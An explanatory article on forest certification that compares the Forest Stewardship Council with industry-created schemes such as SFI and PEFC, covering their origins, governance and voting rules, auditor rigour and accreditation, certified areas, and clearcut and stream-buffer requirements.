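# Forest certification: competition between the Forest Stewardship Council and industry-created schemes

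## What is forest certification, and why did rival schemes appear?

Forest certification is a voluntary arrangement in which an independent auditor checks a forest against published rules. If the forest passes, its owner may sell the timber as certified, and products made from it may carry a label. The practice spread in the 1990s, and certificates now cover roughly a tenth of the world's forests, mostly in North America and Europe. Environmental groups and their allies founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993. Timber companies and landowners responded by creating rival schemes, the largest of which is the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in North America. Most of these schemes now belong to an umbrella body, the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC).

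The legal scholar Errol Meidinger (2003), in *Forest Certification as Environmental Law Making by Global Civil Society*, argued that certification programmes do work usually done by governments when they publish general rules and appoint organisations to check who complies. Unlike a state, which can fine a landowner who ignores its rules, a scheme can only withhold its label. Its influence over a forest owner therefore depends on how much buyers care about the label and whether the owner can get one from another scheme with easier requirements.

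### From the forest to the shelf

A certification label on a pine plank is based on a standard, the set of written rules that a forest owner or company must meet. The organisation that owns the standard and the label is called a scheme. FSC's standard consists of ten general principles for every forest in the world, criteria that spell out each principle, and indicators that national or regional groups write for local conditions. One criterion calls for safeguards for rare and endangered species and for control of "inappropriate" hunting, but as Meidinger (1999) pointed out in *"Private" Environmental Regulation, Human Rights, and Community*, somebody still has to decide which safeguards suffice and which hunting is inappropriate. Few regions had finished their indicators at that time, so auditors and applicants often worked out the meaning of the rules forest by forest.

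The owner of the pine forest hires a certification body, which is an auditing firm, and pays for the audit. The firm compares the owner's plans and practices with the standard, then grants or refuses a certificate. The scheme has no part in that decision. SFI (2025), for instance, states in its progress report that it has no role in determining who gets a certificate. Most schemes require monitoring while the certificate is valid and a new certification after a set number of years.

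A forest owner who pays the auditor might prefer a lenient one, so somebody has to check the auditors too. In accreditation, a higher body approves and supervises the certification bodies. FSC at first accredited them itself. By 1999 it had approved six, which Meidinger described as essentially consulting firms, four of them run for profit. FSC now relies on a separate organisation, Assurance Services International, for this oversight. SFI leaves accreditation to two national bodies, one American and one Canadian, that are not specific to forestry.

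Certified logs look like any other logs, so a sawmill that buys both certified and uncertified timber can't tell them apart without records. Chain of custody is the tracking of certified wood from forest to finished product, and each business that processes or trades the wood along the way needs its own certificate. If one of them lacks a certificate, products made from the wood after that point can't be sold as certified. Chain of custody accounts for far more certificates than forest management does. FSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 68,037 certificates for chain of custody and 1,678 for forest management, about forty to one.

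The tracking rules also determine what a label means on a given product. FSC found them contentious from the start, because large manufacturers buy from many sources and would have to keep their certified supply separate. Under a compromise FSC had reached by 1999, solid wood, such as the plank, had to come entirely from certified forests, but paper and chipboard could carry the same logo with up to 30% of their material from uncertified land.

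The label is the last step and the only one shoppers see. FSC first meant it to certify "sustainably managed" forests. It later changed the wording to "well-managed" because, according to Meidinger's interviews, the label would have lost credibility if a certified forest turned out years later not to be sustainable. An auditor can observe how an owner manages a forest today but can only predict whether it will still sustain the same harvest and wildlife in eighty years.

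### Why environmental groups turned to buyers

In the 1980s, alarm over the loss of tropical rainforest led campaigners in rich countries to call for boycotts of tropical timber. But boycotts hurt careful loggers as much as careless ones, and owners who cannot earn money from timber may see more value in turning the forest into farmland. Shoppers who wanted to buy from careful loggers had trouble identifying them, because sellers could call wood sustainable without letting anyone inspect the forest. Schulz (2013), in *New Governance and Industry Culture*, notes that firms can still put such claims on their products without certification, but that an outside check gives the claims legitimacy.

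Furniture makers were among the first to propose a remedy. The Woodworkers' Alliance for Rain Forest Protection was a group of small North American workshops whose members worried about their own use of exotic hardwoods. By 1990 they had concluded that the trade needed a system for certifying sustainably produced tropical hardwood, and that environmentalists should set it up as quickly as possible.

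The International Tropical Timber Organization, a body of states charged with developing policies to protect tropical forests, had already received a proposal for a certification system. Some members suspected it was a disguised boycott, and others thought it was unworkable. Many environmental organisations decided that the process had failed and would not improve tropical forestry soon enough, so they took up the woodworkers' plan instead.

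At the 1992 Earth Summit, the United Nations conference on environment and development in Rio de Janeiro, governments discussed a legally binding global policy on forests. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Forest Certification Programs* (2011), developing countries opposed any binding agreement, mostly because they feared it would hurt their trade. The summit instead produced a statement of forest principles that was not legally binding.

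Cashore, Auld and colleagues (2007), in *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?*, say this failure is why many leading environmental groups moved to certification. In their account, the groups gave up on state authority and sought to make producers comply through wood buyers. Buyers could reward certified producers with market access or higher prices, and punish uncertified ones through boycotts and campaigns against named companies. Boycotts therefore remained in use, and certification gave campaigners something definite to ask a company for.

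The woodworkers had settled on a non-governmental system two years before Rio, and the tropical timber talks had already disappointed its supporters. Rio is therefore better understood as the event that ruled out a governmental alternative than as the origin of the idea.

WWF, the international conservation organisation, became the main promoter of the plan. It and the MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, gave the project substantial funding, and the founders launched FSC in Toronto in 1993. Its stated mission was to promote "environmentally responsible, socially beneficial and economically viable management of the world's forests". FSC adopted its principles the following year, when its members were still largely European and North American environmentalists. Governments could give money but not join. Companies could join, though economic members held only a quarter of the votes in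 the first years. FSC's executive director nevertheless insisted that it was not an environmental pressure group and that its standards incorporated the interests of all the main parties.

The FSC was small in 1998, when its international office in Oaxaca, Mexico, had roughly a dozen staff and ran on about $1.2 million. But although concern about the tropics had started the movement, the founders had written principles for all forests, including temperate and northern ones. Timber companies that had never cut a tropical tree now faced rules for their own land, written mostly by people outside the industry.

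### The industry and the landowners respond

The American Forest & Paper Association (AF&PA), the trade body of the large US timber and paper companies, founded SFI in 1994, though SFI's anniversary timeline starts in 1995. The association's roughly 130 members made 85% of American paper and owned 90% of the country's industrial timberland, which was about 13% of all US timberland.

Like FSC, SFI asked companies to commit to written principles, including prompt replanting and water protection. The main difference was who checked compliance. Each company's chief executive wrote an annual letter and the company filled in a questionnaire. The association's staff read both, and the association then publicly affirmed that the company complied. Meidinger reports that the designers deliberately left out on-the-ground audits by third parties. According to the Congressional Research Service, companies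 could also choose which criteria to measure themselves against. By 1996 SFI counted 52 million acres (21 million hectares) as enrolled. None of that enrolment depended on an outside auditor, because the association did not offer outside verification, even as an option, until 1998.

The scheme did have one real sanction. In 1996 the association made participation a condition of membership, and about 15 companies apparently had to leave. This suggests that SFI required companies to do more than sign up, but the evidence is weak because the association never named the companies and some seem to have left for other reasons.

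The American Tree Farm System, also run by people in the timber business, is older than SFI. It dates from 1941, half a century before FSC, and serves small private woodlands of ten acres or more. Schulz found from archival records that state forestry employees originally worked alongside industry to enforce the system's rules, so it did not begin as pure self-regulation. In Canada, the forest products industry association asked the national standards body, the Canadian Standards Association (CSA), for a forest standard, which CSA issued in 1996.

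By the end of 1999 about a dozen countries had national certification programmes, some of them offshoots of FSC and others responses to it. A small national label is of limited use to exporters, because their foreign customers may never have heard of it. In mid-1999 European landowner groups therefore set up the Pan-European Forest Certification Council (PEFC), which later changed its name but kept its initials, and opened to schemes from other continents. PEFC lets each national scheme keep its own standard and has outside assessors compare the scheme with an international benchmark. Schemes that pass are endorsed and may use the PEFC label. PEFC endorsed SFI in 2005 and has also endorsed the Tree Farm System and the Canadian standard. SFI had begun with letters from chief executives, but its auditing rules had changed considerably by the time it gained the international label.

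### What each side wanted

The companies behind SFI were fairly open about their motives. Meidinger, who interviewed participants in the 1990s, found that the association's members widely felt the industry had lost public credibility and had to do something about it. They were also responding to FSC and to the ISO 14000 series, international standards that require a company to run an environmental management system but set no level of performance in the forest. And they wanted to avoid "finger pointing" and competition among themselves over environmental records. A common programme suited that aim well, because every member had to join and the association itself declared that all of them had met its requirements.

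*Canada's biggest sustainable forest label has a clear-cutting problem*, an article in the magazine Corporate Knights, quotes Peter Wood as saying that the industry's schemes appeared to be "deliberately trying to detract from the efforts of the Forest Stewardship Council". Wood teaches forest management at the University of British Columbia and has studied certification since 1999. He is also a party to a Canadian legal complaint against SFI, which says the complaint has no merit. Schulz, who has no stake in that dispute, lists the wish to undermine a more rigorous programme among the reasons firms in general join certification schemes, along with market pressure, higher prices and the hope of forestalling regulation.

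The evidence from the founding years supports part of the charge. SFI's founders were reacting to FSC, and they designed the programme to keep outsiders away from the checking. Meidinger thought it seemed designed to narrow the human rights issues that companies had to consider and to help them "manage" local communities rather than share decisions with them. But the same study also found a significant commitment to environmental protection in SFI's principles, which were far removed from the "cut and run" logging of earlier generations. A company can want both to limit the effect of a rival scheme's rules and to improve its own forestry, and the early record does not clearly separate the two motives.

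Small landowners complained instead that certification was expensive and poorly suited to them. An audit of a family's forty hectares costs far more per hectare than an audit of a paper company's estate, and a family that fells trees once a decade has little income to cover the expense. The Congressional Research Service adds indirect costs, such as new monitoring systems or a smaller harvest, and notes that the hoped-for market advantage had rarely appeared in the United States. In the 1990s, about 60% of American forest land was in small or non-industrial holdings. FSC's principles say that plans and monitoring should suit the scale of the operation, and FSC introduced group certificates that many small owners could share. But Schulz still listed the cost to small owners among the open questions in 2013, and FSC's European figures suggest that the complaint had some merit. Hermanowicz,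 Tagle and Maynard (2025) report in *FSC Community and Family Forests Programme* that just over 4 million of the more than 63 million hectares certified there in August 2025 were in the programme for community and family forests.

### How much forest each scheme covers

The industry and landowner schemes now cover far more land than FSC. The figures below come from each scheme's own publications.

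| Scheme | Certified area | Date | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSC | 171.4 million hectares | 2025 | Worldwide |
| PEFC, including SFI | 296.0 million hectares | December 2025 | Worldwide |
| SFI alone | 140 million hectares | 2025 | United States and Canada |

FSC's certified area grew by 7.4% in 2025. Only 13.5 million hectares, about 8% of the total, are tropical, although the certification movement began with the rainforest. PEFC (2026) reports 161.3 million certified hectares in North America and 81.8 million in Europe. Both organisations have expanded since mid-2011, when FSC had about 143 million hectares and PEFC about 233 million.

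Among PEFC-endorsed schemes, certified area has shifted towards SFI. The Canadian standard covered more than 160 million acres (65 million hectares) in 2010 but now covers 11.5 million hectares, while SFI covers 116.3 million hectares in Canada alone. Many Canadian companies seem to have switched from the Canadian standard to SFI. The Tree Farm System has also shrunk, from more than 26 million acres (10.5 million hectares) in 2011 to 4.9 million hectares now.

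Published figures for SFI's certified area differ slightly. PEFC lists 144.9 million hectares, four-fifths of them in Canada, which is nearly half of PEFC's worldwide total. In April 2026 Corporate Knights reported more than 150 million hectares, 76% of them in Canada. The higher figure is probably old and not a sign of recent growth, since it is close to the 150 million in SFI's progress report (2024).

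Adding the FSC and PEFC areas overstates the world total because some owners hold both certificates, so their land appears in both sets of statistics (PEFC 2019). The two rivals have jointly estimated this overlap since 2016, and PEFC's *Facts and figures* puts it at about 63 million hectares in mid-2023. Subtracting that from the latest combined area leaves a little over 400 million hectares, though this figure is rough because the dates differ. Canadian sources imply a similar total. Natural Resources Canada's *Key Facts* (2026) reports that Canada had 162 million certified hectares in 2024, or 41% of the world's certified forest, which implies a world total of about 395 million. *What is Forest Management Certification in Canada and Why Does it Matter?*, from the Canadian industry association FPAC, gives 154 million hectares and 38%, which implies about 405 million.

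## Who writes the rules, who checks them and who pays?

FSC and SFI now describe their governance in almost the same words. Both give environmental, social and economic interests equal voting power, and both have accredited outside auditors issue certificates. In a published comparison, SFI (2023) treats the two schemes as equal on these points. The similarity is recent, because SFI spent its first years inside a trade association. One large difference remains, which is that FSC's members vote on its core rules, while SFI's board approves its standard.

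### How FSC makes a rule

FSC's highest authority is the General Assembly, a meeting of all its members held at least once every three years. Under FSC's current statutes (FSC, 2026), each member belongs to one of three chambers. The economic chamber is for forest companies, manufacturers, retailers and certification bodies. The social chamber is for trade unions, Indigenous organisations and development groups, and the environmental chamber is for conservation groups and researchers. Each chamber holds a third of the votes however many members it has, so a timber company that joins dilutes the votes of other companies without reducing the environmental groups' share.

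Each FSC chamber splits its votes equally between a northern and a southern half, which roughly correspond to richer and poorer countries. Individual members together can hold no more than 10% of the votes in their half, so a company would gain little by recruiting dozens of sympathetic consultants as individual members.

Any member can propose a motion if two others second it, as FSC US explains. To pass, the motion must meet three conditions, which FSC's *Rules of Procedure for the General Assembly 2025* (2025) sets out:

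- Members with more than half the voting power in every chamber take part.
- More than half the votes in every chamber are in favour.
- At least two thirds of all votes are in favour.

Abstentions count towards turnout but not towards the result.

Suppose that companies want to relax a limit on pesticides. Give each chamber 100 points and assume that everybody votes.

| Who supports the motion | Economic | Environmental | Social | Total in favour | Result |
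|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies alone | 100 | 0 | 0 | 33.3% | Fails |
| All companies and all social groups | 100 | 0 | 100 | 66.7% | Fails, with no environmental majority |
| A narrow majority everywhere | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55% | Fails, short of two thirds |
| Nearly all companies, with majorities elsewhere | 90 | 55 | 60 | 68.3% | Passes |

A motion with unanimous support in two chambers and none in the third fails, even though it has two thirds of the total vote. If one chamber is only just in favour, support in the other two must average about 75%, so a motion with narrow majorities in all three chambers also fails.

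A sixth of the assembly's voting power is enough to block a motion, far less than it takes to pass one. Northern companies have that share because they hold 50 of the economic chamber's 100 points, and if they all vote no, the chamber has no majority. *FSC chambers update*, published by Preferred by Nature, a non-profit that also audits forests for FSC, describes a dispute between northern and southern companies over controlled wood, the uncertified material that companies may mix into some labelled products. Most southern companies wanted to strengthen the rules or phase them out, while most northern companies thought the rules were much too strict.

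The voting rule protects the existing standard both from companies that want to weaken it and from environmental groups that want to tighten it, but it doesn't cover the agenda. Before the 2025 assembly, members ranked the policy motions in a survey that counted every member equally, without the chamber weights. The assembly took up motions in that order, and any it didn't reach lapsed. A chamber with many members therefore had more influence over which motions came to a vote than over the results.

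At the 2025 assembly in Panama, members voted on 36 motions, and FSC names 16 that passed. One of them requires a roadmap for a digital system to control the volumes of wood that companies sell as certified, which would help to catch traders that sell more certified wood than they bought. FSC's *Voices from the General Assembly* describes traceability as one of the most debated topics of the week, and FSC's *Motions Outcome* lists an earlier motion, from 2020, for tracking volumes across the whole system. The 2025 agenda in FSC's *Motions Outcomes* also included motions to strengthen the oversight of auditors and to create a fourth chamber for Indigenous peoples, but these are not among the 16 that FSC names as passed.

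Once FSC members pass a motion, the board can't change it. If the board finds the motion impossible to carry out, it has to report back to the members. The board has twelve members, four from each chamber, with two of the four from the North and two from the South. Certification bodies, trade associations and state-controlled enterprises can vote in the assembly but can't sit on the board.

The national groups that write FSC's detailed indicators copy its chamber structure. FSC US has a board of nine, with three members from each chamber, elected by American members, while FSC Canada's board already has four chambers. National standards can set different limits. American owners may convert up to 2% of a certified forest to other uses, and Canadian owners up to 5%.

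### SFI leaves the trade association

SFI began inside the trade association AF&PA, whose staff checked the companies' own reports. *The Sustainable Forestry Initiative Program*, by the forestry consultant Sampson, gives a favourable history of these years but acknowledges that the arrangement ended because market research had shown that running the programme inside the association limited its credibility.

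The association gave up control in stages over about seven years. It first created a 15-member Sustainable Forestry Board, with seats divided equally among conservation groups, industry, and academics and other professionals. The trade magazine TTJ dates the board to 2000, and Sampson dates its authority over the standard to 2001. In January 2002 the board became legally separate from the association. According to SFI's *Annual Progress 2007* (2008), the board controlled the standard, certification procedures and complaints from 2002, but became the sole governing body for the whole programme only in 2007, when SFI Inc. was founded as an independent charity. PEFC had endorsed SFI in 2005, two years before SFI claimed full independence.

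Before the separation, a panel of 18 people from universities, government and conservation groups reviewed SFI's annual reports. At first it checked only whether AF&PA had correctly analysed the data that companies supplied. In 1999 the panel, AF&PA and three outside organisations set up a project to look at forests directly. Its two foresters made just over 50 field reviews in three years, and the panel concluded that the reported progress was accurate. That is weak evidence for a programme covering tens of millions of hectares, particularly as AF&PA had helped to create the project.

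Outside auditing grew quickly once SFI offered it. Auditors certified about 283,000 hectares in 1998, the first year, and Sampson expected the certified area to pass 34 million of the 45.7 million enrolled hectares by the end of 2002.

SFI's board now has 18 seats, split equally among the environmental, social and economic sectors. The SFI website lists 16 members (five environmental, five economic and six social) and a US Forest Service official who attends as a liaison. The economic members run companies such as Weyerhaeuser's Canadian business, Sierra Pacific and Clearwater Paper. The environmental members come from the Arbor Day Foundation, the Nature Conservancy of Canada and the American office of the conservation union IUCN, but also from two professional bodies, one for foresters and one for arborists. The social members include a trade union official, the head of a First Nations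 forestry council and Tennessee's state forester.

Companies can't outvote the other two sectors on the board of the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). But directors from those sectors aren't necessarily very critical of logging, and none of the groups behind the Canadian legal complaint against SFI has a seat.

Anyone may comment when SFI revises its standard. According to SFI, nearly 2,300 people and organisations took part in the revision that produced the 2022 standards, through written comments or online seminars. SFI published the comments with its responses, and a panel of experts from outside the industry reviewed the process before the board made the decision.

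### Does a balanced board make a scheme independent?

Sustainable Brands' *New Report Finds Forest Certification Program Misleads Consumers* quotes Todd Paglia, who led the campaign group ForestEthics, as saying that SFI's seal was "governed and financed by the logging industry". SFI answered similar charges in Canada by saying that industry holds only a third of its board, which addresses who governs the scheme but not who finances it.

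FSC also takes money from the companies it certifies. A 2014 version of its *Statutes* lists licence fees for the use of its trademarks as the first source of revenue, ahead of grants, donations and membership dues. FSC may also accept gifts from private companies if they carry no restrictions that would affect its independence. Taking industry money therefore does not by itself distinguish a captured scheme from an independent one, though a scheme that also has charitable grants can more easily withstand losing a large company.

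Both schemes depend on voluntary participation. No forest owner has to be certified, and an owner who dislikes a new rule can leave or move to another label. FSC faced this problem after 2014, when it began to require certified companies to preserve at least 80% of their intact forest landscapes, which are large areas of forest with little sign of human disturbance. *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification* (Isman, 2024) reports joint research which found that Russian logging concessions with intact forest then became less likely to obtain or keep an FSC certificate than concessions without it.

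In 2025 FSC's members passed a motion entitled "Moving beyond fixed thresholds to outcome-based conservation for Intact Forest Landscapes". The title doesn't show whether the motion will weaken protection. The voting rule required a majority in the environmental chamber too, so companies can't have passed it alone. Environmental groups may have decided that a strict rule protects little forest if the companies that own intact forest leave FSC. They may also have had ecological objections to a single percentage threshold.

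A balanced board stops companies from writing the rules by themselves, as AF&PA's members could in the 1990s, but the people running a scheme can still worry that companies will leave. An environmental group critical of industry can join FSC, vote against a rule and, with enough allies in its chamber, defeat it. At SFI, the same group can comment on a rule but has no such vote.

### From contract to certificate

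An owner who wants an FSC certificate chooses a certification body from those accredited for the region and pays its fee. FSC does not set the fee, but it requires each certification body to publish a general fee schedule, a rule that Isman says it does not fully enforce. She surveyed forest managers in 24 languages and obtained 387 usable price quotes. The median fee was about $7,400 a year, or roughly 40 cents per hectare, with a range from one cent to $20 per hectare. Under SFI, too, the company hires and pays the firm that audits it.

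Auditors make a full assessment in the first year and another every fifth year, with a shorter surveillance audit in each year between. In a surveillance audit they check only a sample of the criteria, which they have some freedom to choose. Isman treats this freedom as one way a lenient audit firm can differ from a strict one.

Auditors grade each fault they find as minor or major. A major fault is a significant failure to meet FSC's core rules, such as a harvest plan that would not sustain the forest cover or a failure to consult Indigenous communities before logging. A minor fault becomes major if the owner has not corrected it within a year. For major faults, the number determines what happens next:

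- With one to four, the owner has three months to correct them. The auditors then return, and suspend the certificate if the faults are still there.
- With five or more, the certification body must suspend the certificate immediately.
- A suspended owner who corrects the faults within a year can have the certificate back. Otherwise the certification body withdraws it.

Few owners come close to suspension. In Isman's data for 2015 to 2019, auditors reported at least one major fault in a quarter of audits and five or more in 2%. She also read 20 randomly chosen audits that contained major faults and found that most corrections required only small purchases, such as protective clothing for loggers. About a third were more expensive, such as an environmental assessment before the owner builds a road. Very few required the owner to cut less timber, which could cost more than $100,000.

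SFI also requires a surveillance audit every year. In 2002 it required these audits only of companies that wanted to put its label on products. After a successful audit, SFI posts a public summary that lists faults and plans to correct them. Anyone who thinks a company should not have its certificate can complain, but the certification body that issued the certificate investigates first. If still dissatisfied, the complainant can appeal to the organisation that accredited that body.

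The two schemes differ most in accreditation. FSC is the only shareholder of its accreditor, Assurance Services International (ASI), although it handed control of the business to ASI's supervisory board in 2017. ASI inspects every certification body at least once a year. Its staff visit offices, read documents, and accompany auditors into the forest or go there afterwards to compare what they see with the auditors' report. If ASI suspends a certification body, that body's clients have six months to find another.

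SFI's two national accreditors are the American board ANAB and the Standards Council of Canada. In 2002 SFI's board introduced qualifications for lead auditors and a yearly peer review of at least one field audit. In 2007 SFI and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) launched an accreditation service for firms that audit wood product suppliers (ANSI, *SFI Issues Open Letter on Value of Forest Conservation Programs*, 2011).

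ASI belongs to the FSC, whose label it protects, so it has a reason to catch lenient auditors but also a reason to avoid a public scandal. The national accreditation bodies have less reason to do either, and they know less about forestry. In a game-theoretic chapter on accreditation, Isman concludes that accreditors should not be profit-maximising companies, and that they improve welfare only if accreditation is compulsory or buyers understand enough to value it.

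### Are SFI's auditors too lenient?

For *Peeling Back the Eco-Labels*, ForestEthics compared ten years of publicly available reports on FSC and SFI audits in Canada. According to Sustainable Brands' summary, SFI's audit teams were smaller than FSC's and took less time, more than half of the SFI reports lacked relevant data, and SFI auditors rarely required further action from the companies.

ForestEthics was campaigning against SFI at the time, which is a reason for caution about how it chose and coded the reports. Team size and hours measure effort, but a small team can still do a good job. A low number of required corrections could mean that auditors overlooked faults, or that the standard was less demanding and there were fewer faults to find. The missing data are a clearer problem, because an outsider can't tell which explanation is right if the public report omits basic information.

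The groups behind the Canadian complaint told Corporate Knights that they had not seen an auditor refuse or remove an SFI certificate because a company failed to meet the requirements. SFI replied that it knew of 19 certificates that companies gave up between January 2022 and June 2024 because they could not meet new requirements.

SFI's reply shows that the 2022 standard had some force, since 19 companies gave up their certificates rather than comply. But those companies chose to leave, and the complainants had asked whether auditors ever take a certificate away. SFI's figure includes no such case. The absence of known cases does not prove that auditors are lenient, because companies that expect to fail may never apply, and those with faults may correct them in time, as most FSC owners do.

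### Lenient auditors inside FSC

FSC's published audit reports allow a better test. Isman used them to study whether certification bodies apply the same standard with equal rigour, and whether owners prefer the more lenient ones. She collected the results for forests that held an FSC certificate in at least one year between 2015 and 2019, in regions with about a third of all FSC certificates.

Simply counting faults would mislead. A strict firm reports more of them, but so does any firm with badly managed forests among its clients, and owners of badly managed forests have a reason to choose a lenient firm. Isman therefore separated the auditor's part from the forest's. In simplified form, her model for the number of major faults in an audit is

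reported faults = r × b + random variation.

Here b is the number of faults that a reference firm would be expected to report in that forest, given its size, its country, how long it has held a certificate and other characteristics, and r is the rigour of the firm the owner chose relative to the reference firm, whose r is 1. If the reference firm would report four faults and the chosen firm has an r of 0.5, the expected number is two. Isman also corrected for unobserved qualities, such as a manager's commitment, that might affect both the choice of auditor and the state of the forest.

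She found that, other things equal, the least rigorous firm reported about a third as many major faults as the most rigorous. If the strictest firm reported six major faults in a forest, the owner's certificate would face immediate suspension. The most lenient firm would report about two in the same forest and give the owner three months to correct them.

Auditors reported roughly twice as many faults when ASI inspected the audit, probably because they are more careful, or less forgiving, when their own supervisor is checking. ASI inspected only about 3% of the audits in the data.

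Isman then modelled owners as choosing each year between the available firms, based on price, expected rigour, familiarity and other features, or going without FSC certification. From their choices, she estimated that owners would pay over $4,000 more, about 40% of the average fee, for a firm that reports one standard deviation fewer faults. But once owners have a certificate, they rarely act on this preference, because changing auditors is costly. Only about 3% of the yearly choices in her data involved a switch.

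FSC could respond by demanding more rigour, but some owners would then leave, and nobody would make them correct their faults. Isman simulated this trade-off, measuring quality by the number of faults that auditors report and owners must therefore correct. As the minimum level of rigour rises, quality across all the forests in her data first increases and then falls. The overall effect stays positive until the minimum has risen by roughly 250%, which suggests that FSC could have tightened its supervision considerably before departures outweighed the gains.

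In practice, ASI can only suspend an auditing firm that is too lenient, not make it stricter. Isman predicts that suspending the most lenient firm would raise total quality by 2.5%, even though participation would fall by almost 6%. It would cost owners and certification bodies nearly $1 million. She estimates the net gain to society at about $23 million, but this is her least certain figure because it relies on what consumers said in surveys they would pay for certified products.

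The model has other limits. It measures rigour only relative to other firms, so it would not detect a kind of fault that every auditor misses. It counts a missing helmet and an unsustainable harvest equally if the auditors graded both as major. It also leaves out several important regions, including Russia, Ukraine, China and most of western Europe, where the data were too sparse or owners' choices varied too little.

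Nobody has published a comparable estimate for SFI. Isman chose FSC partly because, in her account, it was the only one of the main schemes to publish audit results. SFI's summaries describe faults only in general terms. The best evidence of lenient auditing therefore comes from the scheme that discloses the most, and it doesn't prove that FSC's auditors are worse. Owners in both schemes pay the firm that audits them, so both have the incentive Isman found to prefer a more lenient one.

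### When FSC's checks failed

In *Flatpacked Forests* (2020), the investigative group Earthsight reported that a Ukrainian state forest enterprise had felled trees illegally while FSC-certified, and that some of the wood had reached IKEA suppliers. Auditors had visited the enterprise and left its certificate in place. Isman crudely estimates from Earthsight's case study that the undetected logging was worth around $100,000 to the enterprise. An FSC audit typically costs a small fraction of that.

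After such accusations, FSC asked ASI to check the certification body's performance. This was the proper procedure, but outsiders had already found the problem. FSC's system is also most needed in places like Ukraine. An auditor may be the only check when the state itself runs the forest enterprise and breaks the law, whereas in countries that enforce their forest laws, others might notice illegal logging that the auditor misses.

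ASI suspended two certification bodies between 2010 and 2020. One was suspended in 2011 and has not been allowed back into Brazil. The other lost its accreditation for Russia in 2015 and, for a few months in 2016 and 2017, for the whole world. These are serious penalties for a company that sells audits, and SFI's critics can point to no similar ones under SFI. Yet Isman found a threefold difference in rigour among the firms that remained, and in 2019 some FSC members called for an investigation into threats to the impartiality of certification bodies.

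Greenpeace International, a member since FSC's early years, did not renew its membership in 2018. It accepted that FSC certification could improve forestry when auditors applied it well, but it no longer trusted the label to protect forests consistently, especially in countries with weak government. FSC said it regretted the decision.

Greenpeace complained mostly about enforcement and did not switch its support to an industry-created scheme. Isman cites a 2021 Greenpeace report among both the criticisms of lax certification and the sources that consider FSC's standard the most demanding available.

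## What does each standard require in the forest?

FSC is partway through replacing its American standard. The revised version took effect on 1 April 2026, after seven years of work, according to FSC US (2026). The previous one, FSC US's *FSC-US Forest Management Standard* (2018), remains valid until 30 September 2027, so two neighbours with FSC certificates may follow different rules until then. The new standard, FSC (2026), covers every state except Alaska and Hawaii. SFI uses a single 2022 standard for the United States and Canada.

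SFI (2021) divides that standard into 13 principles, 17 objectives, 41 performance measures and 114 indicators. FSC has about 206 main indicators, judging by FSC US (2025), which reports that 81 of them make up 39.3% of the total. These counts are a poor guide to strictness. For example, FSC's rule on streamside buffers counts as one indicator but has 25 regional supplements.

FSC usually words an indicator as a statement that the auditor must find to be true, for example that old growth "is protected from harvesting". Many indicators also have guidance notes, which owners don't have to follow, and some of FSC's most specific figures appear only in these notes.

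### Clearcuts and streams

In even-aged forestry, loggers remove most or all of the trees in an area at once, and the next generation grows up together. FSC's national rule requires the resulting openings to be consistent with the area's natural disturbances, such as fires and storms, but gives no acreage. FSC sets binding maximum sizes for openings in natural forest only in its Pacific Coast, Ozark-Ouachita and Mississippi Alluvial Valley regions.

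FSC treats streams similarly. Owners everywhere must set buffers "adequate for protecting and restoring" water quality, and most regions add minimum widths. The table shows how much the regional rules differ.

| FSC region | Clearcut limit in natural forest | Buffer on each side of a year-round stream |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific Coast | 60 acres, with an average below 40 | 150 feet if it can support native fish or supplies homes, otherwise 100 |
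| Ozark-Ouachita | 20 acres, or 2 acres in the Ozarks if no trees are left | 75 to 250 feet, depending on slope and soil |
| Mississippi Alluvial Valley | Average of 40 acres, and 20 acres if no trees are left | 75 to 250 feet, depending on slope and soil |
| Appalachian | No binding figure (guidance suggests 25 acres if no trees are left) | 80 to 165 feet, depending on slope |
| Rocky Mountain | No figure | 50 feet, or 100 on steep slopes |
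| Southeast | No figure | No figure (based on state best practice) |

SFI has long limited the average size of a company's clearcuts to 120 acres (about 49 hectares). The limit applies only to the average, so a company can offset a very large clearcut with several small ones. SFI sets no buffer width of its own for streams and relies on each state's best management practices, the official guidelines for keeping soil and pollution out of water.

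On the Pacific Coast, SFI allows an average clearcut three times as large as FSC does. The two standards differ much less in the Southeast. FSC sets no binding limit on clearcut size in natural forest there and, like SFI, bases its stream rules on state guidelines, although it adds requirements for shade, wildlife habitat and the mix of trees along the bank.

FSC is also more permissive in plantations. Outside the Pacific Coast, plantation clearcuts that leave no trees standing may average up to 40 acres. A single clearcut may reach 80 acres, or more if the owner can justify it from the best available information. The average for all plantation openings, including those that keep some trees, may be up to 100 acres, not far below SFI's figure.

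### A harvest on the Pacific Coast

Suppose a company in FSC's Pacific Coast region owns a 100-acre block of natural forest. A salmon stream runs along one edge for half a mile, and the company wants to clearcut the whole block at once.

Under FSC's rules, it first has to set aside a buffer of at least 150 feet from the high-water mark. On level ground this takes up about nine acres:

- In the inner 50 feet, or about three acres, loggers may take only individually selected trees. They must generally keep heavy machinery out, except at designated crossings.
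- In the outer 100 feet, or about six acres, they may take single trees or small groups, as long as the remaining canopy still shades the water.

The other 91 acres are too large for one clearcut, because no opening may exceed 60 acres. Two openings of 60 and 31 acres would average 45.5, above the limit of 40, so the company would need smaller openings elsewhere on its land to bring the average down. Alternatively, it could divide the area into three. The new trees in one opening must also average at least five feet tall and three years old before loggers clear the one next to it.

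In any of these openings larger than six acres, the company must also leave 10% to 30% of the basal area, which is the combined cross-section of the tree trunks. The share depends on the stand's age at harvest. A stand's average yearly growth rises for some decades, peaks and then declines. The company must leave more than 20% if it cuts well before the peak, but 10% to 20% may be enough if it waits until the peak or later.

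Waiting also allows a larger clearcut. At the peak, the size limits rise by a fifth, so the maximum becomes 72 acres, and each further decade adds 12 acres. A company that waited twenty years beyond the peak could clear up to 96 acres in one opening, enough for the whole 91 acres, provided that its openings averaged less than 64 acres. FSC doesn't give this allowance to a company that bought the stand when it was already that old.

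SFI's size limit would allow the company to clear the block in one operation, because 100 acres is below the 120-acre average. The company would have to leave whatever buffer the state's rules and guidelines prescribe. In a state with wide buffers, the two schemes might differ little at the water's edge, and the main differences would be the size of the opening and the trees left standing in it.

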